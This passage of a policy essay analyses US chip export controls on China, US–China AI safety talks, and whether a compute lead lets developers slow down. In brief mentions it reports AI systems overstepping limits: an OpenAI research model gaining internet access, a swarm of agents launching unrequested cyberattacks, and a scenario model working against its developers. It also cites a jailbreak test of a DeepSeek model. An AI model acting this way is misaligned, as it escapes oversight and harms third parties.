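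China did not accept the proposal immediately. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) listed AI among the subjects of the talks but did not address the proposal. Four days later, Xi told Trump that the right approach was to "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. He was probably complaining partly about the controls, though he did not mention chips in that passage. He also said the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI and should work together to prevent its misuse.

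After the summit, both governments said they would set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting due by November. But the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out.

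The governments have not publicly defined which incidents would require a warning. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that the governments have not said what a warning would contain. An American model that broke into a Chinese hospital's network would presumably require one. It is less clear whether a company would have to report a model that tried to escape its test environment and failed. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) found in mid-November that public statements also did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

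A channel between the two governments is useful only if both answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Chinese officials said the American action had not created the right atmosphere for talks. A warning about an AI system might come at a similarly tense moment. A government could mistake a cyber incident involving AI for deliberate escalation, according to a paper from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy.

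### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Six days later, the United States announced its rule on rented chips. The leaders still met for about an hour, and they also discussed trade, Taiwan and Iran.

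The public accounts describe no new commitment on guardrails. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks, and keep AI under human control. It doesn't say that Trump agreed. Neither Xinhua's report nor Reuters' account of an interview Bessent gave the next day mentions a session of the dialogue that the White House had promised by November.

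Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, according to the Reuters account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's summary of the meeting mentions human control of AI in general but not military decisions. The Lima statement was firmer because both governments published it and it concerned one specific decision.

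Bessent also described the military commitment in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second version would let AI begin smaller attacks without a human. Both versions leave it unclear whether a person must approve an attack or only be able to stop it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the commitment would work.

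In the same interview, Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the military commitment, and that the United States had reduced China's remote access to chips. He also called the American lead in AI the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Washington evidently sees no contradiction between restricting Chinese AI and cooperating with China on some AI risks.

### Chinese objections to the controls

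China has said for years that the controls damage cooperation. On 18 October 2023, the day after BIS announced its tighter rules, Xi presented a Global AI Governance Initiative that opposed disrupting the AI supply chain through "unilateral coercive measures". The Chinese delegation complained in Geneva, and in July 2025 Li Qiang called the shortage of AI chips an obstacle to AI development. The *Qiushi* essay of November 2026 blamed export controls for the fall in trust between the major powers.

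These statements probably do not fully explain China's conduct. There is no public record of China cancelling AI talks over a chip rule, and it went ahead with the Shenzhen meeting three days after one of the strictest rules. It has, however, broken off other talks for political reasons. After Nancy Pelosi, then the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled or suspended eight kinds of contact with the United States, including climate talks and meetings between military officers. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

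American restrictions can stop a meeting. In June 2023 China refused to let its defence minister, Li Shangfu, meet his American counterpart in Singapore, citing the sanctions the United States had imposed on Li in 2018. But those sanctions applied to Li personally, so a meeting would have been humiliating in a way that talks between other officials are not.

China's objections to the chip controls therefore look more like a bargaining position than a condition for talking. They may also be meant for other countries, since Beijing presents itself as the power that wants to share AI. In 2024 the United States cosponsored a Chinese resolution at the United Nations that called for a "non-discriminatory" business environment for AI. Doing so did not require it to change any export rule.

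Still, China could attend the summits without cooperating fully on AI safety. Trump and Xi also had tariffs, Taiwan and rare earths to discuss, so China had good reasons to keep meeting even if the controls made it less willing to share information about AI. Nobody outside the two governments can tell how candid the Chinese negotiators have been.

### What scientists have agreed

Unofficial talks have continued alongside the official ones. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had attended two secret meetings with Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University have held a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, the year BIS put Huawei on the Entity List.

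The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Western and Chinese scientists, began in Britain in October 2023, the month BIS tightened the chip rules. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both Turing Award winners, agreed on several "red lines", including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The scientists met again in Venice that September and in Shanghai in July 2025, when the two governments had no AI dialogue.

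Scientists in both countries understand many of the dangers similarly, and the controls have not prevented them from saying so. Agreement is easier for them than for their governments because they don't have to decide how much computing power each country may have. *China-U.S. Cooperation After Resuming Intergovernmental Dialogue on AI* (2026), from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, says such exchanges now take place amid "expanding controls," competition and distrust. China's own travel limits on AI researchers may prove a more direct obstacle than the US controls.

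The controls could discourage Chinese companies from joining international safety efforts. In May 2024 Z.ai was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. In January 2025 BIS put it on the Entity List for allegedly helping China's military modernisation. The listing did not concern the commitments, but other Chinese companies could reasonably conclude that joining an international safety agreement would not protect them from American restrictions.

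### Do the controls keep cooperation shallow?

The controls could limit cooperation by making it riskier for Chinese laboratories to share information. A laboratory that tells Americans how it tests a model may also reveal how capable the model is. BIS now says it wants to undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips, so evidence of a strong model could lead to further restrictions. There is no public evidence that a Chinese laboratory has withheld information for this reason, but officials who want to exchange testing methods will have to deal with the risk.

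An agreement to limit training would be even harder, because it would depend on counting chips that some Chinese companies now have reason to hide. China would also want to discuss its access to chips, a subject Washington excluded from the September talks.

However, other factors could well explain why the two governments have agreed only on warnings and exchanges. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reports that both leaders had rejected calls from American technologists to slow development. An agreement to limit training would therefore have been unlikely even if Washington had been willing to discuss chips.

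Vague commitments are also common on subjects that have little to do with chips. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised to discuss nuclear risks, but they set no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). If three governments with decades of experience in nuclear diplomacy can agree on so little, the chip controls aren't needed to explain why the AI commitments are vague.

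Some people who want more cooperation would start with modest aims. A Chinese scholar quoted by aisafetychina, a newsletter on Chinese AI safety, calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and recommends incident channels, exchanges on testing and joint exercises. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* finds that past dialogues lasted when meetings were regular, the subject was narrow and both governments saw some value in them. Their model for an AI dialogue is a 1998 agreement under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea, though China cancelled those meetings too after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

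By that reasoning, leaving chip controls out of the talks may even have helped. If officials had put them on the agenda, China could have withheld incident warnings until it got better chips, and American critics could have attacked the talks as a way to weaken the controls. Leaving the controls out makes a small agreement easier to reach, though it also makes a large one less likely.

### The Cold War embargo

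The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated under a much broader embargo. From 1949 to 1994, Western governments used a committee known as CoCom to coordinate restrictions on sales of computers, machine tools and many other goods to communist countries. During those years, the two superpowers agreed on a hotline, a partial ban on nuclear tests and several treaties limiting their weapons.

Even a serious breach of the embargo did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from agreeing on arms control. In 1987 Americans learned that a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba had sold the Soviet Union machine tools that could make quieter submarine propellers. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. That December Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to eliminate their countries' intermediate-range missiles.

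The closest precedent for the AI channel is a 1971 agreement that required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war. It also required advance notice of some missile tests. The two governments agreed to these warnings while the US and its allies, through CoCom, were restricting sales of advanced computers to the Soviet Union. Chip controls do not prevent Washington and Beijing from similarly agreeing on what requires a warning in AI.

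The comparison is weaker for agreements that limit AI. When the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaty limiting long-range missiles in 1972, the Soviet Union made its own missiles and had at least as many long-range ones as the United States, so it could accept a limit without settling for a weaker position. Both sides could also count missile silos from satellites, whereas AI chips are much easier to spread out and hide.

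CoCom was also less of a shock than the chip controls, because it existed before any of the arms treaties and the Soviet Union had never relied on Western computers as Chinese laboratories relied on Nvidia. The embargo's strictness also changed over time. Western governments approved more exceptions during the 1970s, when relations were better, and the United States stopped approving most of them after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when arms control also stalled. The state of relations probably influenced both trade and treaties.

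The 1946 negotiations over atomic energy may be a better guide to how China would respond to proposed limits on computing power. The United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, under which it would give up its bombs only after an inspection system was in place. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb three years later. China has about a seventh of America's AI computing power, so a treaty that froze both countries' totals would leave it at a similar disadvantage. China might refuse even if the controls ended, because American companies would still have far more money to spend on chips. But the controls make refusal more likely, since Beijing already suspects the motives behind foreign calls for a slowdown.

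## Does a lead in computing power make the leader more careful?

China would probably refuse a treaty that froze its disadvantage, but the United States could still slow down alone if it were far enough ahead. This is the main safety argument for the chip controls, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has made it most fully. In February 2025 he told ChinaTalk that if the two countries were level, both would have good reason to keep developing AI whatever the risks, but that a country two years ahead could perhaps spend six months of its lead on making its AI safe. He said a country can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding its rival back, but speeding up leaves less time for care. He saw export controls as a way to avoid that trade-off, though he admitted they might not work.

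Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar argument in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought a lead of a year or two would be much safer than a lead of only a month or two. But his argument depended less on chips than Amodei's did. He thought China might make enough chips of its own, and he worried more that Chinese spies would steal secrets from poorly guarded American laboratories.

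The safety case for restricting China's computing power needs four claims to be true:

1. The controls widen the American lead.
2. American developers spend part of that lead on safety.
3. China does not respond in ways that cancel the benefit.
4. The lead lasts until the dangerous period is over.

The controls have probably added a few months to the American lead in models, so the first claim is plausible. The others depend on how people behave when they are ahead or behind.

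### What leaders did with earlier leads

In November 1944 American investigators found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near an atomic bomb. The United States had started the Manhattan Project because it feared a German bomb, but the project did not slow down after the discovery. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left on moral grounds. The United States also kept building missiles after it learned in 1961 that it was far ahead of the Soviet Union.

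A lead has sometimes made restraint easier to accept. In 1963 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, urged the Senate to approve a treaty with the Soviet Union that partially banned nuclear tests, arguing that the United States was ahead and that the treaty would help it stay ahead. President Nixon gave up biological weapons unilaterally in 1969. He could do without them because the United States had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme.

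More recent evidence from AI companies suggests that a lead allows more care. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, when it had no close competitor, and spent about six months testing it before release. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that competition had led OpenAI to give testers only days to examine new models, but most of that competition came from other American companies. Anthropic also held back its first Claude model in 2022, partly to avoid starting a race, but the release of ChatGPT started one.

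### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it did so because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI would have had the same reason to stop if China had been level with it, so the pause is weak evidence about the effect of a lead.

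Anthropic's delay is better evidence. The company postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks was "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of 6 to 12 months, close to the quarter he had suggested in 2025.

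Amodei also said the United States has a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. We would expect him to say this if the safety case is right, but he also supports the controls and so has a reason to present them as working.

The delay was too short to change much. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the effect. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that if it kept doing this while AI progress accelerated, the full automation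 of AI research would come about two weeks later. These estimates measure only the delay, and six weeks of security work could matter more than a three-day delay if it prevents someone from stealing the model.

Amodei's reasons for slowing down are a bigger problem for the safety case. In January 2026 he still thought that slowing down was essentially impossible because autocracies would carry on, according to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*. By September he was calling for a slowdown, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out unrequested cyberattacks in an incident involving the company Hugging Face. Neither reason was a larger American lead, so although the lead may have made caution possible, he wanted it out of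 fear. He also thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and that is at least as long as the whole American lead he described in November.

President Trump, by contrast, was reluctant to add guardrails because he feared losing the lead. Amodei had hoped that holding China back would reduce the need to speed up, but Paul Triolo argues in *The Cairo Review* that Washington did both. When Amodei proposed slowing down, Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. People who see any slowdown as a gift to China will presumably oppose one no matter how large the US lead is.

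The administration has accepted some precautions. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a White House accord recommended steps similar to Anthropic's use of outside evaluators with employee-level access. Using evaluators delays a company much less than a pause does.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) says that closing loopholes in the controls and stopping distillation could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months, but it is vague about how the country should use it. It calls the lead "critical breathing room" for democracies to set rules for AI. Yet in its best scenario the lead is still growing in 2028, which would be surprising if American developers were using much of it to proceed more cautiously.

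### Do American companies use up the lead themselves?

Suppose the best American company is nine months ahead of China and two months ahead of the next American company. If it slows down alone, it loses first place after two months. It can use the other seven months of its lead over China only if its American rivals slow down too. Tighter controls might raise its lead over China to twelve months, but it would still be only two months ahead of the next American company.

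Amodei answers that American companies, unlike the United States and China, all have to obey the same laws. He wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the commercial race would make it increasingly hard to focus on the risk of AI acting against its developers' intentions, and that legislation was the only solution. In September he added that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law limits agreements between rivals. How much of the lead anyone can use therefore depends mostly on Congress and the president.

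Some of his competitors seem willing. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to his September plan, as Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Karpf also points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so a slowdown might suit it better than it would suit its rivals. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic that month. He said both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to Mok (2026) in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*.

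### Would China take more risks or steal models?

In the model of lead and enmity, a follower that fears losing cuts its precautions. Chinese companies do take less care by some measures. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. American government testers used a common jailbreaking method and found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

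These figures do not show that the controls made Chinese companies less careful, because they do not compare the companies' precautions before and after the controls began. A shortage of chips may also reduce the harm a careless developer can do, because a developer with fewer chips trains smaller models.

Stealing a model could erase the American lead much faster. The weights of a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, the size of Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, take up 2.4 terabytes at one byte per parameter, which fits on a portable drive. The controls make theft more attractive because stolen weights give a country the results of training that it lacks the chips to do. But they also make a stolen model less useful, since China would still need chips to run many copies of it and to train a successor.

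Chinese companies and spies would want American AI secrets even without the controls. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets about AI chips and data centers while secretly working with Chinese companies. According to the indictment, he began copying files in May 2022, five months before the first chip controls.

The *AI 2027* scenario shows how a follower could remove the leader's margin through theft just before the leader needs it. In the scenario, Chinese intelligence has to choose between stealing an American model immediately and waiting for a better one, since a theft would lead the company to tighten its security. It steals one in February 2027. The United States responds with cyberattacks, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. Later that year, the American company's newest model shows signs of working against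 its developers, with China only about two months behind. The committee in charge has to decide whether to slow down, and the story has a separate ending for each choice. These events are invented, so they aren't evidence of what China would do.

### Threats of sabotage

A state that cannot catch up could try to stop the leader instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts this and argues that it could keep the peace, an idea it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state rushes to build superintelligence, the paper argues, its rivals face disaster whether that state controls the system and dominates them or loses control of it. The rivals therefore have reason to interfere, first by secretly degrading the state's training runs and in the extreme by bombing its data centers. If every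 state expects its rivals to respond this way, none should rush to build superintelligence.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes the situation between the AI powers. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities, and let rivals see what happens inside them.

A wider lead may not always be safer. The closer the United States gets to an overwhelming advantage, the more reason China may have to attack before it is too late. But the threat of attack might also force the United States to slow down, even if its leaders would rather not.

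People who want to race usually assume that superintelligence would give the winner decisive power over everyone else. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that this assumption makes racing self-defeating, because a rival that believed it would risk war to avoid losing. The winner might also lose control of its AI, or its government might use the AI to end democracy at home.

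They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather have both hold back than win a race, and races only because it doubts the other. Matt Sheehan sees it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country would do better by racing even if it were certain that the other would hold back. If they are right that it is a trust dilemma, any damage the controls do to trust is especially harmful, because distrust is the main reason the race continues.

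There are good reasons to doubt that China would attack. Rendall and colleagues note that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that cyberattacks might not stop a project, and that it is hard to imagine a country risking nuclear war over a rival's apparently harmless research. They think an attack would become more likely if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself very fast. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but held back, even though China did not yet have a bomb.

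*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that MAIM also requires laboratories to be secure enough to keep out terrorists but open enough for rival states to watch and sabotage them. The chip controls may make this balance harder to keep, because Chinese-made chips are harder to count, while the largest American data centers will remain easy to find.

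### Does denying China chips make an attack on Taiwan more likely?

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. The analyst Ben Thompson argued in *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (2025) that the controls give Beijing less to lose by attacking Taiwan, because if China cannot buy TSMC's best chips, a war that destroyed its factories would hurt the United States much more than China. Thompson would prefer to sell China chips and keep it dependent on Taiwan.

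Fear of falling permanently behind could also push China towards war. Japan attacked the United States in December 1941, months after an American oil embargo. It had perhaps two years of oil left and expected its position to get worse. Anthropic has called 2026 a likely "breakaway opportunity" for American AI, and a Chinese official who agreed might conclude that waiting was dangerous. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

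But the comparison with oil is weak, because Japan's navy could not operate without imported oil, whereas China's armed forces can fight without Nvidia's chips. China also still buys many of TSMC's less advanced chips. Chinese customers provided about 11% of TSMC's revenue in 2024, so China would lose a lot in a war even under the current controls. Restricting China's computing power may also make an invasion harder by limiting the AI available for drones, cyberattacks and planning.

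China could not expect to capture a working supply of AI chips either. TSMC's factories depend on foreign parts, software and maintenance, and Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable the most advanced machines.

Destroying the factories would help China catch up only slowly, because the United States would keep the chips it already has. Starting from the current shares of computing power, China would need about four or five years to catch up even if American computing power stopped growing and Huawei doubled its output every year. In a war, Huawei would probably also lose some of the foreign equipment it uses.

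The controls seem unlikely to determine whether China attacks Taiwan. China wanted Taiwan long before anyone made AI chips there, and its leaders have to consider whether an invasion would succeed and whether the United States would fight. The controls would matter more if Chinese leaders came to believe that the winner of an AI race would dominate China for good, a belief common among Americans who support the controls for the sake of safety.

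### Danger in two years or in ten

The controls help most if the danger comes soon. Amodei said in 2025 that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but called this "almost irrelevant" because he expected the critical period in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest.

China seems unlikely to catch up in the next two years, and Huawei is currently falling further behind Nvidia. According to an analysis cited by Anthropic, Huawei's output of computing power relative to Nvidia's will halve in 2027. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. To close the present 25-fold gap in output, Huawei's output would have to grow about 38% a year faster than Nvidia's for ten years, or about 24% a year faster for fifteen.

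The table gives a rough idea of how much difference timing makes. It assumes that computing power doubles every seven months and that, without the controls, the United States would have 2.3 times as much of it as China, the rough estimate based on electrical capacity. The figure of 11 times comes from a study, cited by Anthropic, of what stricter controls could achieve. Both figures for 2036 are invented.

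| Situation | American computing power relative to China's | Change in the American lead in computing due to the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 7 times | 11 months longer |
| 2028, with smuggling and renting mostly stopped | 11 times | 16 months longer |
| 2036, if China's chip industry has made up for the controls | 2.3 times | None |
| 2036, if the controls have made that industry stronger than it would have been | 1.5 times | 4 months shorter |

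Chinese models are now only about a seventh to a half as far behind US models as the gap in computing power suggests. If that ratio holds, a 16-month US lead in computing power in 2028 would mean a lead of roughly two to eight months in models.

If the danger is ten years away, China has time to replace what the United States withholds. American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, concludes that the Cold War embargo delayed its targets in acquiring technology but did not stop them. The United States could then have little or no extra lead and face a more distrustful China, with Chinese chips that it cannot count or cut off. However, a ten-year wait probably means slower progress, and a given gap in computing power would then amount to a longer lead. If computing power doubled only every two years, a sevenfold gap would equal more than five years of growth.

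Timing also affects which controls matter. Restrictions on selling and renting chips reduce China's computing power almost immediately. Restrictions on chipmaking machines take years to work, so they would do little about a danger in 2028, but they are the main way to delay China's own chip industry into the 2030s.

How long the danger lasts also matters. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could make a great difference, so a lead of several months might cover a useful part of the time he wants. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any lead the United States has over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He would try to slow China down only if those negotiations failed and China seemed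 determined to race.

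## Could the controls be changed so that they restrain the race at less cost to trust?

The United States restricted China's access to AI chips without first trying the negotiations that Lifland recommends, so the practical question now is how to change the existing controls. Any change could affect both the American lead and how strongly Beijing believes that Washington would exploit Chinese restraint.

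### Enforcing the present rules

The United States could widen its lead by enforcing its own rules. *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), a study by the research firm Rhodium Group, estimates that the United States would have 12 times as much computing power as Chinese companies could use in 2027, instead of 6 times, if Washington stopped smuggling and unlicensed remote access and withdrew the H200 licences. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) cites a forecast that makes this plausible. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would have come from rented data centers abroad by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggling. Losing both would turn a sixfold gap into roughly a tenfold one, before counting the H200s.

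Catching smugglers probably damages trust less than writing new restrictions, since Beijing already knows the rules. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that China keeps a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington's next chip move goes further. But Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, said China's response would depend on the harm to Chinese companies, and strict enforcement of the November rule would harm them a lot.

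Washington probably would not keep up the effort. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying Chinese customers with American computing power, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November, after the affair became a scandal. Tracking the chips would help, but CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft Chip Security Act does not specify consequences for owners who fake a chip's signals.

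### Restricting machines while selling some chips

Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues for selling China highly capable chips, though not the best ones, because scarcity makes Chinese companies invest more in their own. It adds that Huawei already sells phones and other devices in much of the world, so foreign buyers might choose its data-center chips once those are nearly as good as American ones. The United States could combine such sales with tight controls on chipmaking machines, so that China could not easily replace the chips it bought.

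Rhodium Group's forecasts for 2030 suggest how much the machines matter. They compare strict enforcement with a policy of letting Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud companies. The table gives American computing power as a multiple of what Chinese companies could use, and converts that multiple into months of growth at the current rate of doubling every seven months.

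| American policy on chips | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 17 times (29 months) | 5 times (16 months) |
| Renting through American cloud companies | 5 times (16 months) | 3 times (11 months) |

The United States would have a fivefold advantage if it rented out chips and Chinese chip production grew slowly. It would have the same advantage if it withheld chips and Chinese production grew fast. Slowing Chinese production could therefore matter as much as withholding chips. However, the supply of foreign machines is only one influence on that production, and withholding chips may be partly why it grows.

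This design could badly damage trust. Controls on machines target China's ability to stop depending on the United States, and selling it chips at the same time would look like Lutnick's plan to get Chinese developers addicted. China might also decline the chips, as it did with most H200s.

The design also needs the cooperation of allies that are now objecting loudly. The MATCH Act, which its supporters hope to attach to the annual defence act, would press the Netherlands and Japan to adopt American rules on chipmaking machines and let Washington act alone if they refused. According to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), it could stop ASML from selling its immersion DUV machines to China and from supplying parts and maintenance for machines already there. A ban on servicing would work much faster than a ban on sales, because factories cannot run these machines for long without spare parts.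 Up to $9 billion of sales are at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports that Germany, France and three other countries backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers. Chinese state media have an interest in exaggerating this split, but Xinhua was repeating Politico's reporting. ASML says a blockade would speed up Chinese toolmaking. It has a financial reason to oppose one, since it earns about a fifth of its revenue in China, but Naura's growth after the Huawei sanctions suggests the claim has some merit.

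### Renting chips under supervision

A company that rents out a chip can see who is using it and switch it off, which it can't do with a chip it has sold. Rhodium Group forecasts that renting under supervision would leave the US lead in computing power 5 to 12 months shorter by 2030 than strict enforcement would. If the lead in models stays between a seventh and a half of the lead in computing power, it would be roughly one to six months shorter.

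This is probably the easiest of the designs to start. The Bureau of Industry and Security already reviews licences for data centers with large Chinese customers case by case, so it wouldn't need a new rule to approve licences for data centers that accept monitoring. Chinese companies have been renting computing power for years, and the Chinese government itself wanted ByteDance and Tencent to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland.

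Renting appeals to Washington because the chips can be switched off, which is also why it doesn't appeal to Beijing. A new ban could cut off rented chips the same day, whereas chips already bought would keep working for years. Chinese laboratories would also have to keep their model weights on computers run by American companies while the US government openly tries to undermine their training. A guaranteed notice period would reduce the risk of a sudden cut-off, but China would still get no equivalent view of American data centers.

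American critics would object that supervision might miss the most important information. An operator can see thousands of chips working on one job for weeks, which suggests training, but cannot easily tell what the finished model is for. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) calls AI chip controls "challenging to target well" partly because exporters and officials lack reliable information.

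### Publishing limits and keeping to them

The US government could also keep its policy more consistent. Brookings describes its decisions on the H20 as "seesawing". After BIS announced it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, companies were unsure whether the parts that repeated older guidance still applied, according to Morrison Foerster. In November 2026 the administration tightened the rules on renting, and within days Trump was lobbying Nvidia to reinstate Jensen Huang, the best-known critic of the controls. Zhou said China was being patient with the United States "as it tries to decide what they want to do".

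A fixed limit on chip power would become more restrictive as American chips improve. If Nvidia's chips keep improving at their recent rate, a limit set at half the power of the best American chip would be only about an eighth of it three years later. China would then gain little from buying chips at the limit. The United States could instead publish a ratio, such as a quarter of the power of the best American chip. That would let everyone plan ahead, but the United States would also be announcing that China must stay behind.

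The larger problem is that a stable rule also helps people who want to get around it. When BIS tightened its limits in 2023 because of chips such as the H800, Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just within the new limits. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, proposes lighter restrictions on chips with security features that make them harder to smuggle or misuse. This would at least reward chipmakers for helping with enforcement, but Chinese buyers might see the features as backdoors.

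Congress could make the limits more stable by putting them into law, but laws are hard to loosen as well as to tighten. In 1974 Congress denied normal trade terms to communist countries that restricted emigration. It lifted the measure for Russia only in 2012, about two decades after Soviet emigration restrictions ended. Chinese officials might reasonably doubt an American promise that a law would be relaxed once China met its conditions.

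### Chips in return for verified safety

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a way for countries to earn access to chips. His Secure Chips Agreement copies the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that do not meet the standards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A similar agency for AI would set safety standards and check compliance. Members of the agreement would refuse to sell large quantities of the best AI chips to any country that failed the checks, but could resume sales once it passed. Belfield sets out four steps:

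1. Governments give every advanced AI chip a unique identity and keep a register of who owns it. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start.
2. The last recorded owner becomes responsible for any missing chip, and inspectors check chips at random.
3. Manufacturers build controls into new chips. These could verify a chip's location, limit how many chips work together, or require several parties to approve a large training run. The strictest version would disable a chip unless an outside authority kept renewing its permission.
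4. Members withhold chips from countries that do not take part in the agency or meet its standards.

Inspectors would need to check only a small random sample of an owner's chips. If the owner had secretly moved 5% of its chips elsewhere, a sample of 60 would reveal at least one missing chip about 95% of the time, however many chips it owned. Inspectors would have to test the chips electronically, since the replica servers in the Supermicro case had convincing labels.

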